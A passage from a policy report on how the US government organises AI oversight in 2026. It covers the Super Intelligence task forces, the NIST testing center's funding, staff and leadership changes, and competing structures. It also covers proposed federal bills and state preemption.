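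The omission matters because the task force has taken on biosecurity, and HHS has most of the government's biological expertise and many of its existing powers in that area. Security officials can judge whether a foreign group wants a pathogen, but they know less about whether a proposed rule would stop a university from doing vaccine research. HHS is also the lead agency for the health sector during a cyberattack, so a committee on critical infrastructure will need its advice about hospitals.

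The science advisers' study could bring in some of that knowledge, but outside scientists can't commit HHS to act. The head of HHS's preparedness office could tell the task force whether the department has the staff to carry out a recommendation. Adding that official would not require a new law or committee. The task force could also ask biologists from the TRAINS Taskforce, which had a health agency among its founding members, to review the draft report.

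### Decisions in November and December

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5, under a memorandum dated October 13. Its members include the FBI and the department's national security lawyers. The task force has a clearer method for avoiding conflicts than the White House group does. According to Bracewell, it will resolve overlaps between investigations by the department's offices and federal prosecutors around the country. When the task force asks, those offices should notify it that they want to open an AI case, and again before they seek charges or settle. These procedures apply only within the Justice Department, where the attorney general can already overrule everyone.

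Attorney General Todd Blanche said the new unit would help the department work with Clayton, according to Engadget. That should make it easier for the White House to learn about criminal cases, but officials who hear about a case before prosecutors bring charges could try to influence it.

The White House task force met again on November 12. According to an administration spokesperson cited by CNA, there was progress on reporting standards and options for encouraging infrastructure companies to disclose attacks. On December 3, officials met the companies that had signed the Accord and announced the deadlines for auditors and standards. Those deadlines are the most definite result so far in any of the areas the task force divided among its leaders. The administration also issued its gene synthesis policy in November, but that carried out an order Trump had signed in May 2025, 17 months before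 the task force existed.

Public accounts of these meetings include no procedure for settling disputes between agencies. A serious dispute would probably go to Wiles or Trump, since the task force reports to them. That can work for a few large decisions, such as whether to stop a model's release. It is a poor way to settle smaller disputes, such as whether NSA should share a test result with HHS, because staff may decide the question isn't worth the president's time.

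### The testing center and the White House

White House influence over the testing center grew throughout 2026, though most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. In April a former Anthropic researcher became the center's director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to the Journal article. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

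In the same article, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that the center's May announcement about new testing agreements disappeared because White House officials had ordered the center to remove it. The instruction to stop publishing assessments followed within weeks.

On October 12 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials, whom it did not name, from the center to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays the report, says neither the White House nor the Commerce Department could immediately be reached for comment.

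The Information's two main sources described the background differently. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around April. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer. Each account favors the official's own side, but both could be true. The officials agreed that the White House was already helping to run the center.

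On November 8 AP reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The two reports are consistent and quote people in different positions, so it is fairly likely that the center now works more closely with the White House. They don't establish whether the three officials have moved or whether anyone has changed a test result.

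Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would carry out policy on such powerful technology. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objected that the administration was leaving model safety to secret executive decisions, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The removal of the first director and the halt in publication make these concerns reasonable, though neither event proves that officials interfered with a test.

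Supporters of the change argue that it could give a small unit more prominence and perhaps more money. The center needs influence, since its results seem to have counted for little in the June decision to suspend access to Anthropic's model. If its experts had worked near Cairncross, they might at least have explained their findings before he and his colleagues acted. OpenAI has also lobbied to preserve the center's power, possibly because it respects the center's testers or because it prefers a civilian tester that can't block a release.

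The arrangement's informality is a problem under either reading. Commerce Secretary Lutnick is legally responsible for the center, but its staff may take instructions from someone else. If a test goes wrong or a report disappears, Lutnick could say the White House made the decision, and the White House could say the center belongs to Commerce. Congress can still question Kratsios and Cairncross, since both hold positions that require Senate confirmation. A short written agreement would make clear which of the three officials is accountable.

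Outsiders could test the two readings by watching what happens next. If the center gets a permanent director and more staff, and resumes publishing assessments of American models, greater influence will look like the better explanation. Outsiders could also compare the center's findings with those of Britain's AISI, which has tested some of the same models. It would be a warning sign if the center repeatedly found fewer problems than AISI, especially in models from companies friendly with the administration.

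Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn raised a different question with AP: what should government testers do if companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators, as the Accord expects? One good answer is to test what company auditors can't, such as classified weapons knowledge, and to recheck a sample of the auditors' work. Clayton and Cairncross could give the center that job now through the working group they run.

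### Choosing among four structures

The government can put the White House, one department, a standing interagency group or an independent agency in charge. It has tried the first three for AI, at least in part.

| Structure | Speed | Expertise | Permanence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House lead, such as the Super Intelligence Force | Can act in days if the president is interested | Borrows it from agencies | Depends on the president | Lowest |
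| Lead department, such as Commerce under the 2024 memorandum | Moderate, since other departments can resist | Builds up if staff stay | Good only if Congress writes the role into law | Moderate |
| Standing interagency group, such as TRAINS | Slow when members disagree | Broadest | Can survive a new president, but members may stop attending | Moderate |
| Independent agency | Slow to create, then fast within its own powers | Has to recruit it | Strongest | Highest on paper |

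A White House lead is the only one of the four that can quickly overrule cabinet secretaries, which makes it valuable in an emergency or a serious dispute, but it is poorly suited to work that takes years. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, according to Hindustan Times, and she has a strong case. Biden's council didn't outlast his presidency, and Trump would have to renew his own task force for it to continue past February.

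A lead department can keep specialists and records from year to year, and developers learn whom to call. But other departments may ignore it, and its own secretary can change its direction. Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed the testing center and rewrote its mission in 2025 without a vote in Congress. In February 2025, Representative Jay Obernolte was planning a bill to put the center into law, according to MeriTalk's *White House Seeks AI Input as Congress Eyes New AI Task Force* (2025). Under his plan, the center would have developed testing methods and standards, many of them voluntary, and organized a pool of technical talent. Such a law would make it harder for officials to reassign the center's leaders or redefine its work informally.

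A standing group is best for assessing a danger that spans several subjects, but it makes final decisions badly because its members tend to protect their own departments and settle for wording that nobody opposes.

Congress has a useful precedent for an independent agency. The Atomic Energy Commission used to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. In 1974, Congress split it up and gave safety regulation to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, partly because critics thought the two jobs conflicted. The testing center has a similar conflict on a smaller scale, since it is supposed to help American AI companies compete and look for dangers in their products.

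Independent agencies are less protected from White House control than they used to be. The FTC is an independent agency, but Trump fired its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and its chairman now helps to lead a White House task force. A new AI agency could face the same pressure. It would also have to compete with companies and existing agencies for experts, and it would face the funding problems that Murdick warned about in 2023.

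Given these weaknesses, a combination makes more sense than any single structure. Congress could make the testing center the lead contact for developers and give its director a fixed term. TRAINS, with NIH or another health agency included, would supply specialists for joint assessments. The White House would settle disputes within a few days. The case for an independent agency is strongest if Congress decides that someone should be able to block a release, because a president would be more tempted to misuse that power than any other.

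Under the combination, the White House could still pressure the testers. One inexpensive protection is for the center to record its technical findings and send them to every agency in TRAINS before anyone at the White House discusses what to do about the model. The president's staff could still reject the center's advice, but they would find it much harder to change the findings.

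## Supplying staff, money and legal powers

The NIST testing center gets $10 million a year, and no company is legally required to do what it asks. More money would pay for more tests, but companies could still ignore the results unless the center also had new legal powers. Using those powers would require more money, because the center's small staff would otherwise have more models than it could test in time.

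### What the testing center has to spend

The agreement behind the 2026 budget gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI but lets it spend only "up to" $10 million of that on the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The center had received the same amount in each of the two previous years. For 2025, NIST (2024) had requested 44 more posts and another $47.7 million for AI research, testing and standards.

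AP puts the center's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while Transformer says the British institute has almost six times as much. Most of the difference comes from how they count the American money. Transformer includes a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing technology, which brings the center to about $15 million this year. The two accounts imply similar British budgets:

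8 × $10 million = $80 million

6 × $15 million = $90 million

Britain's institute also has more than three times as many staff as the center, according to Transformer. NIST's budget shows 93 posts for all of the agency's AI work in 2026 but doesn't list the center's staff separately.

In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration asks for 34 new posts at the center and an increase in its budget from $11 million to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the new total as $28 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations. Before the June halt in publication, NIST expected to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. If Congress pays for eight reports, it could require the center to release at least their main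 results.

Less than a third of the increase would go to salaries and benefits. Most of the rest would pay for research contracts, other services, equipment and running costs, so counting staff alone would understate what testing requires.

The same request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Much of that money was for one-time projects that Congress had chosen, but even without them the cut would be 28%. NIST's biotechnology program would lose 35%, even though NIST may need more biologists for the DNA screening duties it took on in November.

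Congress hasn't settled any of this. The House version of the budget would give NIST about $1.3 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $1.1 billion, and its summary doesn't give a figure for the center. The fiscal year began on October 1, but Congress has frozen spending at last year's levels until December 11. Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reports that Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat from Washington, wants to extend the freeze until the new Congress takes over. That would further delay the center's 34 posts.

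An agency may also be unable to spend its appropriation quickly. In 2025 NIST had $51 million for AI but committed only about $38 million. It had 81 AI posts but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff. The administration had frozen most federal hiring for much of that year, so 2025 may be a poor guide to 2027, but it shows that a budget increase achieves little if an agency can't hire.

### What other agencies spend

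The administration requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI work in 2027, including support for seven AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, according to Government Executive (2026). That is about 44 times the request for the testing center, but its main purpose is to improve energy systems, not to look for dangerous abilities in frontier models. The supercomputers and the department's weapons specialists would be useful for testing if someone assigned them to it.

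NSA's budget is secret, so the public can't tell how much it spends on the classified cyber benchmark. The administration has proposed further cuts to CISA. The Senate plan would give the Bureau of Industry and Security $414.2 million, which should be enough to fund the database repairs that Allen priced in 2023.

The White House science office has a small staff and duties that extend well beyond AI. A hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026) shows a 2027 request for $8 million and 33 full-time posts, compared with 24 posts in 2025. Under the reported White House plan, the office's director, Michael Kratsios, would also help supervise the testing center.

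Executive Order 14409 gave agencies new work but no new money. The Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury did not specifically request 2027 funds for the clearinghouse it had to set up. Treasury must therefore pay for it from money it already has, and may have to cut back on other work.

### Two directors in one year

The testing center lost two directors in 2026. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, was in charge during the June dispute over Anthropic's models, but by mid-August the center again had no permanent director, and the head of NIST still runs both NIST and the center.

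The center still has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer. Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting models to do what people intend. But two departures in a few months, including Burns's after less than a week, make it harder to recruit people who have secure jobs at AI developers.

### Why hiring is difficult

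Most of the scientists in NIST's 2027 request would earn $143,913 or $169,279. In FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Kratsios says people who can test models could easily earn more at private companies. He wants them to join the government for "tours of duty", which would let a researcher accept lower pay for a year or two without giving up a career in industry.

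Higher pay would be cheap compared with the rest of the program. The 34 new salaries add up to $4.9 million a year, so doubling them would cost another $4.9 million, plus benefits. Getting legal permission would be harder. Congress limits what agencies can pay, so it would have to give the center an exception, and other NIST scientists might reasonably ask why they didn't get one too.

Federal hiring is also slow. NIST assumes in its budget that the new posts will be empty for an average of a quarter of the first year, so 34 posts would provide about 25 person-years of work in that year. A developer could release a new model before someone hired to test the previous one starts work.

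Security clearances add further delay because investigators can take months to check a candidate's history, finances and foreign contacts. People who aren't US citizens generally can't get a clearance, which excludes many AI researchers from classified work. New staff can do unclassified tests while they wait, but they can't see the nuclear or cyber results that might matter most. Matheny's 2023 proposal to clear outside experts for short-term and part-time appointments would help if agencies started the checks before they needed them.

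Conflicts of interest are hardest to avoid among the best-qualified candidates. Someone who has worked at a frontier developer probably owns shares in it. Federal ethics law generally bars employees from working on matters that affect their own finances, and the shares can be hard to sell if the company is private. The center could keep a former Anthropic researcher away from Anthropic's models, but it would lose that person's advice on the systems they know best. Tours of duty create another conflict, because a tester who expects to return to industry may not want to offend a future employer. The center could reduce both risks by having people with different backgrounds review each important result.

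Officials have taken some steps to recruit more staff. Executive Order 14409 directed the Office of Personnel Management to hire cybersecurity specialists more widely through a program called the U.S. Tech Force. The House Science Committee has also approved the Workforce for AI Trust Act, according to the committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*. Neither step replaces a permanent director who can promise recruits that their work will matter.

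### The limits of an executive order

A president can order an agency to use the powers and money that Congress has already given it, for example by directing NSA to write a benchmark or telling prosecutors which crimes to pursue first. The president can also order conditions on contracts and grants, within the limits of the laws that created them.

An executive order can't create a duty for private companies without a legal basis. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. So President Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers relied on the Defense Production Act. Executive Order 14409 doesn't impose such a duty, and the law firm Alston & Bird notes that the order's section on cybercrime creates no new criminal authority. Prosecutors still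 have to use existing laws on fraud and computer break-ins.

The next president can also revoke an order with a signature, as Trump did with Biden's. Repealing a statute takes a vote in both chambers and either the president's agreement or a veto override. Developers deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on compliance and scientists deciding whether to join a federal agency therefore have more reason to rely on a statute than on an order.

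### What the main bills would do

Romney doubted in 2023 that senators would ever draft a bill on the stages of AI development. Fifteen months later, just before he retired, he introduced one with four colleagues, including Hassan. The table compares it with later proposals.

| Bill | Agency | Compulsory for companies | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | A new office in Commerce | Reports on large data centers, customer checks, federal review before a frontier model's release | Civil and criminal penalties | Expired in January 2025 |
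| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Energy | Federal testing before release | At least $1 million a day | Expires in early January 2027 unless passed |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft (June 2026) | Commerce, through the testing center | Hiring a licensed auditor | None for rejecting the auditor's advice | Stalled; its authors are trying to pass parts of it separately |
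| AI Security and Innovation Act (2026) | Commerce, through the testing center | No new testing duty | None | Passed the House Science Committee in June 2026 |

Romney's bill was the closest to Alstott's proposals because it covered hardware, development and release. The new office it proposed could have stopped a release if the developer had not done enough to prevent biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber misuse. The bill appeared about two weeks before the end of that Congress, too late for serious debate.

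Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the 2025 bill. It would make developers give the Energy Department information about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would bar them from releasing those models until they complied. It would also have the department test for loss of control, which the cyber benchmark under Trump's order does not cover. A company that illegally kept a model available for 30 days would owe at least $30 million. That could ruin a start-up, but a developer with billions in revenue might accept the fine in order to release a model early.

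Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft would instead have private organizations audit frontier models, and the testing center would license and oversee the auditors. The center would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, with an authorized budget of $100 million. The draft would improve on the White House Accord because an auditor that overlooked serious problems could lose its license. But developers would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations, so the public would still depend on companies' willingness to fix the problems auditors found.

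The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, has moved further because it requires less of companies. It would put the center into law and authorize $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) covered the committee's unanimous vote for the bill. The vote didn't double the center's budget, because an authorization only sets a limit on spending and the money has to come from an appropriation.

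Obernolte thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million a year. He offered an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the exact cost. Two people familiar with the talks told Transformer that House rules also capped the figure at $20 million. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum.

The bill also provides for a study of whether to move the center or make it a separate agency within Commerce, and of what further powers it needs. The House Science Committee's June 16 text sets requirements that apply "if" the secretary conducts the study, which suggests the secretary could decline. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Energy, Defense or State Department, partly because Commerce's main job is to promote business.

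Even the center's supporters disagree about its purpose. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that Obernolte emphasized testing models for the agencies that regulate particular industries. Kratsios agreed that Congress should make the center permanent but wanted it to focus on standards. Standards help companies agree on how to test models, but someone still has to test each new one.

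Other bills deal with reporting. The House Science Committee approved the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act in the same package. Moran's incident reporting bill and the FRONTIER Act would put duties on developers themselves.

### State duties and federal preemption

States have created some of the duties that federal law lacks. California requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, generally within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois will require annual outside audits. These laws give developers clearer instructions than the White House has, but federal testers can use reports filed with a state only if someone shares them.

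The June draft would also have temporarily overridden certain state AI laws, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Most Democrats thought this part was too broad, and Transformer says it left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. Obernolte does see a role for states. In Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026), he describes a federal "lane" and a state "lane", with Congress setting the boundary.

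Trump has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered federal agencies to sue states whose AI laws were "onerous" and to restrict their access to certain federal funds. The order made exceptions for laws on child safety, data center infrastructure and states' own purchases of AI. The order can pressure states, but canceling a state law would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

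Kratsios argues that a patchwork of state laws favors the largest companies because they can afford lawyers in every state (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). This concern is reasonable for rules that apply to thousands of ordinary businesses, but weaker for frontier safety laws with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, because very few small companies can afford to train a model of that size.

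A single national rule would be simpler for developers and could give federal officials the information they need. But if Congress overrode state laws immediately and gave an agency two years to write replacements, developers would have fewer duties in the meantime than they have now. Congress could avoid this by leaving each state duty in place until its federal replacement takes effect.

### Arguments against new federal powers

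The largest developers might capture the agency that regulates them. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for federal legislation, and expensive requirements could keep out smaller competitors, though a company-size threshold would spare most start-ups. More government staff and funding would also make capture less likely, because a regulator that can't run its own tests has to rely on what companies tell it.

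Delay is a stronger objection, especially to mandatory testing. Suppose that Congress required tests of 20 models a year and each took eight specialists six weeks:

20 × 8 × 6 = 960 weeks of work.

If each specialist works 46 weeks a year, 21 could test all the models, provided the models arrived at a steady rate. But if half arrived in the same three months, the center would need about 42 specialists to avoid a queue. If Congress let a developer release its model when the government missed a deadline, an understaffed center might approve a dangerous model by default. It would be better to fund enough testers for busy periods and let them do research the rest of the time.

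Opponents also fear that new rules would help China catch up. That risk depends on what a law requires. Requiring developers to report incidents takes staff time but doesn't delay products, so it is unlikely to change who leads in AI. Banning the release of models until they are tested could delay each release by weeks, which would matter more if Chinese developers faced no similar wait. This is a good reason to limit mandatory holds to models with the most dangerous abilities, but not to reject reporting requirements.

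The November elections made new laws more likely. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, and finds some Republican support for measures as strong as compulsory kill switches. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives to override him.
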